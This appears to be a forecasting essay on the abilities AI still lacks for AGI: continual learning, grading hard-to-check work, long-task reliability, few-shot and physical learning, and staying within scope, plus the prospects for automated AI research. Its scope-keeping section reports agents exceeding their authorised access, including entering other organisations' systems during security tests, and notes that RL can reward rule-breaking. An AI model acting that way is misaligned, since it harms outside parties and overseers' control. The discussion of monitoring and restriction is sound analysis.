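Naam's figures suggest that AI systems do less well at real work than on METR's tests, so some ability that the work requires is probably missing or weak. Whether developers know how to build AGI depends on whether they know how to supply such abilities. Hassabis, Sutskever, Karpathy and the critics of LLMs repeatedly name four: learning on the job, learning where answers are hard to check, reliability on long tasks, and learning from few examples, especially in the physical world. Events in 2026 added a fifth, staying within instructions. Progress on each gap can be divided into four steps: developers can name the gap (step 1), have a method that works in limited cases (step 2), can predict what resources the method needs and how much it will help (step 3), and have made it work at the scale needed (step 4).

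### Learning on the job

For continual learning, a developer can keep a system's experience in the model's context, in an external memory, or in the weights.

The simplest place to store a model's experience is its context. Before each new task, the harness adds transcripts of earlier attempts and their results. The model can use them immediately, without training, but they take up limited space and add to the cost of every answer.

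An external memory holds notes, instructions or old cases outside the model, and the harness retrieves the ones that seem relevant. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, points out that people can inspect an external memory and in principle undo changes to it. Knowledge in the model's weights is quicker to use but harder to edit or audit.

Updating the weights means training the model again on its experience. This risks catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new damages what the model already knew. The damage can occur because a network spreads each piece of knowledge across many weights, and each weight helps store many pieces. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) notes that even a successful correction to one fact can weaken unrelated abilities. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the human brain divides learning between the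 hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly in patterns that barely overlap, and the neocortex, which changes gradually.

Researchers have several ways to limit forgetting, which IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes. Replay mixes old examples into the new training. Other methods add spare capacity for new skills, or restrict how far important weights can move. DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation, from 2017, restricts them by training the model to minimise

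L = L_new + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here L_new is the error on the new task, wᵢ is a weight's current value, wᵢ* is its value after the old task, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight. The constant λ sets how strongly the method protects old skills. If one weight matters a hundred times as much as another, moving it the same distance from its old value adds a hundred times as much to the penalty. After many tasks, though, most weights may matter to at least one of them, which leaves little room for new learning.

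Self-distillation, a more recent method, uses the model as its own teacher. One copy is given extra information, such as a worked solution, and another copy learns to produce the same probabilities without it. Because teacher and student are similar, the training should disturb other skills less. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) reports that the method's developers have claimed nearly seamless learning of new tasks.

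#### Experiments with context and memory

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested how much frontier models improve with experience. In one of their six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels. It may make 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. They ran each system with and without its earlier experience and calculated

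gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score, which is a gain of 25%. Even a perfect learner might not reach a gain of 100%, since it would have to explore before it knew anything. The best gain across the six tasks was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept notes instead. A more elaborate memory system running on GPT-5.4 gained 8.6% and cost about twice as much to run as the best system. Keeping the whole history in context was the simplest method, and it did better than most methods designed for learning from experience. Agents often held on to mistaken early beliefs despite feedback. On a task about disease outbreaks they learned almost nothing, although experts had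 judged its patterns learnable.

Memory can also make agents perform worse. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues) tested agents on sequences of tasks arranged so that they could reuse earlier solutions, and on sequences not arranged this way. On the second kind, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made performance worse. One cause is that a lesson from one kind of task can mislead an agent on another. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that retrieving lessons only for the kind of task they came from raised the average score on code repairs from 0.713 to 0.816.

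Still, some memory is usually better than none. In *SCLATE* (2026), all ten models scored higher with every memory system tested than with no memory. But replacing or supplementing a harness's own memory with another system lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

A larger test, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), has 120 sequences of five professional assignments, and an agent must pass each assignment to unlock the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all the assignments and finished 23.3% of the sequences, even with feedback and a second try. These results don't separate learning from general ability. A system that learned nothing but had a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would pass about 46% of all the assignments and finish about 24% of the sequences. If the later assignments are harder, though, a constant pass rate could conceal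 some learning.

Experience can also save time without improving the final result. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents series of related machine-learning problems, normally with 30 minutes for each problem. After a quarter of the time, agents that kept their earlier sessions led those that started afresh by an average of 24 points out of 100, but by the deadline the lead was only 1.2 points. For Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the average final result was slightly worse with the earlier sessions than without them.

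#### Experiments with weight updates

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared adapting a model through its context with adapting it by updating its weights. The test used a model with 9 billion weights on 109 tasks from four environments, including a single software project and a simulated laboratory. Each task was scored on attempts made before the model had adapted to that task, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks.

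One RL method has the model attempt a task 16 times and compares each attempt's score with the group average. If four attempts score 1 and twelve score 0, the average is 0.25. Training then favours each success in proportion to the 0.75 by which it beat the average, and discourages each failure in proportion to the 0.25 by which it fell short.

Without any adaptation, the model succeeded 28.8% of the time. Putting past attempts in its context raised this to 49.4%, and adding RL raised it to 51.6%. Most of the gain came from context, but context also led the model to skip inspecting the current task and checking its work. RL helped restore both habits. Another experiment provided evidence for weight updates. In a simple text game from *AgentOdyssey* (2026), the best-performing agent combined further training with short-term memory, although it became worse at answering diagnostic questions.

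*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested eight methods on three unrelated subjects in turn. One method, which rewrites the model's instructions, improved performance on financial questions by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain when it moved on to biology, so a system can forget even when its weights stay fixed. A form of self-distillation was the only method to finish at or above the original model's score on all three subjects. But distillation was slow to replace old facts with ones that had since changed on Wikipedia, which suggests that making a model retain more can make it harder to correct. Reinforcement learning replaced the old facts more effectively but was sensitive to errors in the reward.

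In November 2026, researchers reported that a model had edited its own weights without ordinary training. The best edit raised its score on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). Each session started from the original weights, so the result doesn't show that a model can accumulate such improvements.

#### Whether continual learning needs a discovery

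In August 2025 Amodei said there was some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed. Transformer reports that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, while Patel and Sutskever saw continual learning as a major obstacle. The experiments give some support to Amodei's view, since context alone made a small model much more successful. Developers also already have ways to combine context, notes and further training.

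A discovery may still be missing, because the sequences in these experiments are short, often tens of tasks, while an employee might learn from thousands over several years. *Always-On Agents* cites a test in which forgetting grew as the interaction got longer, and nobody has shown how much lasting skill a given amount of experience produces. A system must also do more than memorise. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* proposes testing whether it can replace outdated beliefs, combine new facts with old knowledge, and notice without a reminder when a fact matters.

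The 2026 experiments move learning over short sequences from the first step to the second, but learning for months or years without losing old skills is still at the first.

### Learning without a verifiable reward

RL needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. If a grader gives 16 essays the same score, each score equals the group average, and the method that Mirtaheri and colleagues used gives the model nothing to learn from.

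A reliable check also makes rare successes useful. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 is correct. With 10,000 independent attempts and a perfect checker, a developer has about a 63% chance of finding a correct answer. If the checker wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, it will pass about 100 wrong ones for every right one. Reliable checking is one reason AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics, where software can check every step of a formal proof.

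#### The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a smoothly flowing fluid can, according to the standard equations, reach an infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI published a proof that it can, and a version of the proof in Lean, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* on 8 September 2026. The proof includes a smooth external force, which the Clay Mathematics Institute's formulation allows. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem at once and solved it in 88 hours, according to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

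On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published a stronger claim, that the breakdown can happen without an external force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported soon afterwards that their paper depended on a numerical certificate they had not yet released. Their claim is therefore best treated separately from OpenAI's.

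On the same day, Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on it and announced the next day that every step was valid, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. A step could be wrong only if all the checkers shared an unnoticed fault.

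Lean confirms that the code proves the statement written in it, but people still have to confirm that the statement is the real Riemann Hypothesis and that the code contains no hidden assumptions. Hindustan Times reported that nobody outside the two teams had yet announced checking the statement of either November proof. Researchers verified the Riemann proof on 23 November, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). The proof is therefore very likely correct. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard had already put his confidence at 98 or 99%.

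Formal recognition will take longer. The Clay Institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians, and a wait of at least two years after publication, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Mathematicians also want to understand why the proof works. Alpöge conceded that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

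Results without a formal check need more caution. OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical papers in October, and some later needed correction or withdrawal, according to Roberts in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*. One paper presented a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, an important problem in geometry. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said it made his work easier, but he didn't know whether anyone understood it. Outside experts had not verified the proof by late November, 72news.ru reported.

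#### Choosing a question

The proofs are weaker evidence that AI can choose what to study. Alpöge chose the general approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps and, in his words, "far outpaced me". The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared them to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

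OpenAI also chose the problem for its agents, after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, as Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI's model had drawn on his unpublished work, which the company denies. Even without that work, it helps to know that a problem probably has a solution within reach, which a researcher choosing among thousands of obscure questions usually doesn't know.

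Lean can't provide a reward for choosing worthwhile questions, because it only checks answers. Other researchers may take years to agree that a question was worth asking. The mathematician Ana Caraiani stressed that mathematics is about building structures and understanding them, as well as proving results. More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned in an open letter that companies' rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of the subject.

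#### Grading other kinds of work

The leading method for work without a verifiable reward is the one Brockman described, in which an AI system grades attempts against written criteria. Preparing the criteria can take a lot of work. More than 50 experts helped build *Continual Learning Exam*, which has 16,125 criteria for 600 assignments, or about 27 each. Every criterion specifies one unambiguous outcome and the evidence needed to confirm it. Such criteria work well for checking that a budget includes certain costs, but they are harder to write for judging whether an article is worth reading or whether a business should enter a new market.

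Those who see this as an engineering problem can point to Amodei's report that skill already transfers from checkable tasks to others. Better models should also be better graders, and experts can keep adding criteria. The argument that a discovery is missing rests on the risk, described earlier, that training reinforces whatever the grader mistakes for quality. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. METR found that models designed no useful evaluations of AI systems, which is consistent with that possibility.

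AI's weakness at hard-to-grade work has a partial remedy, since graders with written criteria work in limited cases. AI also lacks the judgement to choose important research questions. People can recognise some of these failures, but nobody has demonstrated a dependable way to train that judgement.

### Reliability on long tasks

In the earlier example, a model with 99% reliability per step finished only 37% of its 100-step jobs. The same reasoning applies to hours of work. If a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour, its chance of completing a task of length t is

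P = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. Setting P to 0.8 gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h. A model with a 16-hour 50% horizon should therefore have an 80% horizon of about 5.2 hours. METR's measured figure is about 3.1 hours, so the model fails more often on fairly short tasks than a constant failure rate predicts.

One explanation is that the model finds some tasks much harder than others of the same length. Suppose its 50% horizon is 128 hours on half the tasks and 4.5 hours on the rest, with a constant failure rate within each group. Its 50% horizon across all the tasks is then about 16 hours, and its 80% horizon is about 3.1 hours. These groups are hypothetical, but they reproduce both figures.

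When a model's mistakes are random, checking and repeating its work helps a great deal. Suppose it fails at 1% of steps. A checker that catches nine mistakes in ten and lets the model repair them cuts that rate to 0.1%, which raises the chance of success on a 100-step job from 37% to about 90%. If the model doesn't know how to do a kind of task, repeating it will mostly produce the same failure, so the developer has to teach the model the skill.

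The proof assistant Lean automatically checks every step of a proof. Software tests are less complete, and many other jobs have no automatic check. Models can review their own work, but Mirtaheri and colleagues found that simply adding past attempts to the context made them do so less. Reinforcement learning helped restore this checking, which suggests that developers can train models to check their work on tasks where a computer can score the result.

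The steady growth of METR's horizons supports the view that reliability is an engineering problem. So far, more training on checkable tasks has enabled models to complete longer tasks. But high reliability is much further away than the 50% horizon suggests. On the logistic curve that fits METR's two figures, a model that succeeds on half of 16-hour tasks reaches 99% success only on tasks of about four minutes. Its horizon would have to double almost eight times before it finished 16-hour tasks 99% of the time, which would take more than two and a half years at one doubling every four months. This estimate extends the curve well beyond the range where it is most informative, but it agrees with Karpathy's experience that each further step in reliability takes a lot of work.

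Software tasks with good automatic tests are at the third step, because scores on them improve predictably with training. Long jobs that need human judgement are at the second step, because developers have useful checks for parts of them but can't yet predict how much dependable performance will cost.

### Learning from few examples and acting in the physical world

Models need far more material than people do to acquire basic knowledge. At a million tokens a week, a person would take about 27,000 years to read the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Chinchilla. Once trained, a model can sometimes learn a new task quickly, as Astra did with ARC Prize's games.

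Someone who considers this gap an engineering problem can argue that the large amount of initial training doesn't matter much, because a developer does it once and every copy of the model can then learn new tasks from a few examples in context. Sutskever objects that models still generalise poorly when a task differs from their training. The experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues also used at least 16 attempts at each task to gather experience, many more than most employees get. Quick learning is therefore at the second step. It works well in some new situations, but nobody can predict where it will fail.

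Inefficient learning takes more time and money when the work is physical. If a robot needs 10,000 attempts of one minute each, it has to practise for almost a week without stopping. A developer can run many software exercises at once, but each extra robot costs money, breaks objects and needs people to reset its surroundings.

Developers use several methods to reduce this practice. In imitation learning, a person operates the robot and the model learns to predict the movements from the camera images. Developers can also train robots in simulation, where mistakes do no physical damage, but a real floor may be more slippery than the simulated one. A third method is to plan with a learned world model, as V-JEPA 2 does.

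Even a good world model will sometimes be wrong about an object's weight or the effect of a push. Ying Wang, Yann LeCun and colleagues have developed a way for a world model to respond to such errors while planning, according to NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026). The method would combine physical skill with a limited form of learning after release.

Flexible skill is hard to achieve. In the Tufts block experiment, for example, the robot models that extend LLMs failed every trial with an unseen fourth block. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) tests more directly whether experience carries over. An agent completes two basic tasks, then tries an advanced task that combines the skills practiced in both. Its performance is compared with how it does when it goes straight to the advanced task.

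Douglas predicted that robotics would start working much faster than people expected. He could be right if larger models and more recordings produce broad skill in robots, as larger models and more data did in language. LeCun thinks robots need a different way of representing the world. Both approaches have succeeded in limited settings, so physical skill is at the second step. Whether AGI requires physical skill to reach a higher step depends on the definition, since HLMI includes physical work and Legg's minimal AGI does not.

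### Staying within instructions

An agent stays within its authorised scope if it follows its instructions and uses only the systems and permissions its user has granted. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that year that agents had gone beyond the limits of security tests and entered other organisations' systems.

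RL can encourage this behaviour, because if an agent breaks a rule, completes the task and receives full marks, training makes it more likely to break the rule again. Researchers plan for this when they design tests. For example, Qin and colleagues hid test scores from their agents so that the agents could not tune their work to the scores.

Developers have three main remedies. They can train the model on tasks with a tempting but forbidden shortcut and score any use of it as a failure. They can restrict the files, passwords and network addresses available to the agent, so that the harness blocks an action even if the model attempts it. They can also have software or another model monitor the agent and pause risky actions until a person approves them.

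A computer can easily check some rules, such as a ban on contacting addresses outside a list. Other limits depend on what the user meant. A person who asks an agent to tidy a folder probably doesn't want it to delete old family photographs, even if the instructions don't mention them. Training an agent to respect such unstated limits is difficult in the same way as training it to write well, because in both cases someone has to judge the result.

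Proving that a remedy works is also hard. If an agent completes 3,000 independent tests without leaving its scope, its true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent doing a million tasks a day would leave its scope 1,000 times, and a monitor that caught 99% of those failures would miss ten. This estimate holds only if the tests resemble later use, which becomes less likely as people give agents new kinds of work.

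Continual learning would make testing even harder, because the system that people use would no longer be the one that testers approved. Gabe Goodhart of IBM said that developers rely on fixed weights to build trust, since a model that worked yesterday should work today. The Rio Times reports that the researchers whose model edited its own weights want a person to approve every new version. Cheng and colleagues had their system test each proposed lesson before storing it, and they observed no harmful additions among the 63 it kept. This result is encouraging for code repairs, where tests are available.

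There is a strong case that engineering is enough to restrict a model's access. Companies have long restricted what employees and programs can do, and these restrictions don't depend on the model's judgement. But a useful agent often needs broad access, and a more capable one may find ways around the restrictions that its developers missed. Developers would need a further discovery for strong assurance that a model will respect its limits in untested situations. The setback did not stop OpenAI for long, since people were using a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by December. But that doesn't show whether the company improved the model's behaviour or relied on tighter controls.

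Scope-keeping is therefore at the second step. A system could do most economically valuable work, as OpenAI's charter requires of AGI, and still stray outside its scope too often for its developer to release it.

### The gaps on the four-step scale

Some gaps appear twice because developers have made more progress on one part than on another.

| Gap | Best method so far | Strongest evidence | Step |
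|---|---|---|---|
| Learning on the job over short sequences | Past attempts in context, combined with RL | Success rose from 28.8% to 51.6% in the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues | 2 |
| Learning on the job for months or years | No demonstrated method | Published gains cover much shorter sequences | 1 |
| Work that is hard to grade | AI graders with written criteria | Experts wrote usable criteria for 600 assignments in *Continual Learning Exam* | 2 |
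| Choosing important research questions | No demonstrated method | People chose the questions behind the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs | 1 |
| Reliability on long software tasks with automatic tests | RL with repeated checking | METR's horizons have grown steadily | 3 |
| Reliability on other long tasks | Self-checking and human review | Checks catch some errors, but nobody can predict the cost of dependable work | 2 |
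| Learning from few examples | Broad pretraining, then learning in context | Astra needed fewer actions than people in unfamiliar games | 2 |
| Acting in the physical world | Imitation, simulation and learned world models | V-JEPA 2 controlled robot arms in new laboratories | 2 |
| Staying within instructions | Training, restricted access and monitoring | Restrictions block known routes, but GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within scope | 2 |

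## Whether automated research could find what is still missing

Nobody has demonstrated a method for getting an AI system to learn on the job over months or years, or to choose important research questions. Developers might still reach AGI without finding these methods themselves, if they could build an AI system that does AI research and finds them. OpenAI has made a fully automated researcher its "North Star" for the next few years, according to *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, envisions "a whole research lab in a data center".

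### One task in place of a list

This plan changes the method claim, which originally required a complete list of the remaining tasks and a known way of doing each. Suppose AGI needs five more abilities, and developers have an independent 80% chance of knowing how to supply each one. The chance that they know how to supply all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Under this plan, they need to know only how to build an automated researcher. Gaps that nobody has noticed also matter less, because the system might find and close them.

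But the automated researcher would also have to find everything else that is missing. If developers have a 60% chance of knowing how to build the researcher, and it then has a 60% chance of succeeding, the combined chance is 36%, hardly better than before.

The revised claim is also weaker than it sounds, because a developer with a sound plan for an automated researcher would know how to search for AGI but not yet how to build it, just as a company that knows how to hire good chemists doesn't yet know how to cure a disease. The time needed would still depend on how hard the remaining discoveries are.

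An AI system might discover how to produce an ability that it lacks, just as engineers who cannot fly design aircraft. For example, a model with fixed weights could run experiments on continual learning in other models. But the plan is circular for abilities that research itself requires, such as reliability on long projects and judgement about which questions are worth asking. If an automated researcher needs these, building one would require developing some of the hardest missing abilities first.

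AI research suits current training methods better than most research. Many of its experiments automatically produce a score, such as a model's prediction error or training time, so developers can use RL to teach models parts of the work.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Altman set OpenAI a deadline of September 2026 for an intern-level research assistant and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. On 6 September 2026 the company announced that, by its own measurements, it had built the intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher planned for 2028 would work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the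 effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

OpenAI's post does not specify a task length or success rate for the researcher. Suppose the intern can do three-day tasks and the researcher must handle three-month projects, about 500 working hours. Task length would then have to double about 4.4 times in 18 months, or once every 4.1 months. That is close to recent estimates of how fast METR's time horizons are growing. A September 2026 paper by 22 researchers gives a similar date. Exame reported that, on some of the paper's tentative extrapolations, AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Naam found slower growth in OpenAI's internal work, which points to a later date.

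OpenAI also published figures on how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day at customer prices. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. As eWeek points out, this ratio doesn't show how many researchers the agents could replace. A slow agent adds more running time than a quick one doing the same job.

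The success rates are more informative. Between January and July they generally rose at several levels of difficulty, as judged by an AI classifier. But people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The analysis covers only tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine, so it probably excludes much of the work that is hard to grade.

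OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by Epoch AI's six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January. They were especially good at fixing research infrastructure, and one team stopped holding help sessions for researchers because so few came. But high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the agents' output. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue, and those are the decisions that matter most when nobody knows what is missing.

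### What Anthropic's index measures

Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index on 17 September. The index uses a scale that Epoch AI developed, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

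Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4. None of the measured work had reached AL5, the level at which a system would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, test a solution and put it into use.

A simple calculation gives a sense of how much 26% could matter. Suppose a project has 100 equal steps, done one after another at a rate of one a day. If 26 of them suddenly take no time, the project takes 74 days instead of 100. In general, if a fraction f of the work takes no time, the speed-up is

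S = 1 / (1 − f)

With f = 0.26, S is about 1.35. Doubling the speed requires f = 0.5, and a tenfold increase requires f = 0.9. This is a form of Amdahl's law, which computer designers use to calculate how much faster a program will run if they speed up one part of it.

The index does not measure f. Work that Claude leads still takes time for both the agent and its supervisor. If it takes a fifth as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of only 1.26. Claude may also speed up work that it doesn't lead. If AI made 90% of the work 2.25 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole project would run twice as fast. The figure of 1.35 therefore limits only what the AI-led work could contribute in this simplified project, and AI's total effect at Anthropic could be larger.

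Agents may also do work that nobody would otherwise have done. If staff complete the same 74 tasks as before and Claude adds 26 minor ones, Claude's share is 26%, but the original work is no faster. In real research, tasks also differ greatly in importance, and many can run at the same time. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and acknowledges the risk in having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work.

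In Mowshowitz's post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi), Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the rest of the work is about as easy to automate as the first quarter. OpenAI expects the rest to be harder, since the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

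### How much faster research has become

Anthropic's estimates earlier in 2026 did not show a sustained doubling of its progress. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview raised their output about fourfold, gentic.news reports. Anthropic calculated that the productivity gain would need to be roughly ten times larger to double overall progress. Ryan Greenblatt disagreed in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guessing that researchers would need to work only about five times as fast. By September, Anthropic's estimate had risen to a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi.

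METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its main estimate was roughly twice the earlier pace, which persuaded the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts. The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The acceleration was clear only when METR included models that Anthropic had not released.

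*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (The Indian Express) reports that staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If both figures are roughly right, the productivity multiple needed to double progress lies between Greenblatt's figure of five and the 40 implied by Anthropic's estimate. But METR found the self-reports hard to interpret, and people may overrate a tool that makes their work feel easier.

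Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. METR also disagreed with Anthropic about how to interpret the company's warning levels. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

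#### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that METR's attribution does not account for growth in the computation used for experiments. He uses a model of Greenblatt's:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × K^0.45

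L is research labour, whether human or AI, and K is the computation available for research. If both double, progress is twice as fast. If only labour doubles, progress is about 1.46 times as fast. Without extra computation, a company would need about 3.5 times as much labour to make progress twice as fast, and about 66 times as much to make it ten times as fast.

Tadepalli reasons that when AI makes researchers more productive, their employer has a strong incentive to buy more computation to test their ideas. Counting that growth in computation reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. One could defend METR's figure by arguing that AI was the reason for buying the extra computation, but a company that could not buy more chips would still get a much smaller benefit from the same AI.

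The amount of code that researchers write is an even less direct measure. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, infers that coding agents alone more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. If researchers had spent half their time on other essential work that they could not speed up, even instant coding could at most have doubled the amount of code they needed. The eightfold rise therefore suggests that other work limited them less than that. But the argument depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him.

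#### Faster progress on what kind of work

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, where developers already have a test and know how to raise the score. Anthropic could double its pace on such tasks without coming any closer to a system that learns for years on the job. METR was told that most of the acceleration came from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone. McCandlish wrote that, in METR's view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

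Nobody has shown that the same doubling applies to discoveries, but the effect would be large if it did. In the earlier illustration, where breakthroughs arrived once every three years on average, doubling the rate would raise the chance of at least one within three years from 63% to about 86%, and the chance of at least two from 26% to about 59%.

### Experiments, computation and judgement

Speeding up one part of research makes the other parts more important. At Anthropic, Claude now produces so much code that human review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Better automatic review might remove that constraint, but some experiments take a long time no matter who runs them. Suppose a new learning method needs three months of use to show whether it preserves old skills, and each version depends on the results of the last.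 Ten versions would take two and a half years, even if an AI designed each one instantly. A simulation could shorten the trials, but researchers would need to know that it resembled a real job.

Computation limits how many experiments can run at once. In August, new security restrictions at OpenAI cut the chips allocated to RL experiments on Astra-class models by 59.2% in a week, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of the fall. OpenAI's researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, so agents that only proposed more experiments would have lengthened the queue.

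Judgement is harder to measure. By June 2026 AI systems had become very good at reproducing published research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can repeat a paper's results when given its code and data, rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. But a model reproducing a paper already knows which question to ask and what the answer should be.

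Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on two research questions from unpublished work for the NeurIPS conference. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. These are only two cases, and the models predate GPT-6.2 Astra. In November, Epoch AI tested Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and four other models on real tasks from its own work, much of which is AI research. It reported in *Our latest work* that none met the standard it expects of employees.

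Some evidence suggests that models' judgement is improving. Anthropic compared models with people at choosing the next step in a research session, and gentic.news reports that the best model made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Developers could train this useful skill further by checking which choices led to better results. But it applies to projects that a person has already started. Deciding which project is worth two years of work is a different skill, with far fewer results to learn from.

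### Searching with many agents

Believers in automated research can answer that a system doesn't need a great researcher's judgement if it can try far more ideas. When OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, it didn't matter if most of their attempts failed, because they needed only one correct proof and a computer could check it.

Testing an idea in machine learning can take much more computation than checking a proof. Suppose agents propose 10,000 new training methods. A small trial of each uses one unit of computation, a full-sized trial uses 1,000, and the developer has 20,000 units. It can run all the small trials and then ten full-sized ones. If the best method does well in small trials, the full-sized trials should be enough to find it. But if its advantage appears only at full size, the small trials don't help, and the chance that it is among the ten methods tested at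 full size is only one in 1,000.

Small training runs are a good guide to a larger model's prediction error, but not to its new abilities. Parallel search should therefore be good at making current methods more efficient, but less dependable at finding an ability that small models don't show at all.

Anthropic already searches this way to some extent. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint. Many were presumably doing routine jobs, and copies of one model may propose similar ideas and overlook the same problems. METR estimates that progress has roughly doubled at a company with tens of thousands of agents, so extra agents evidently add much less than the same number of independent researchers with their own computers would.

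### The feedback loop

The strongest hopes for automated research depend on recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which better AI does better research and so produces still better AI. Faster research alone does not guarantee that the loop will keep accelerating, because each new advance may be harder to find than the last.

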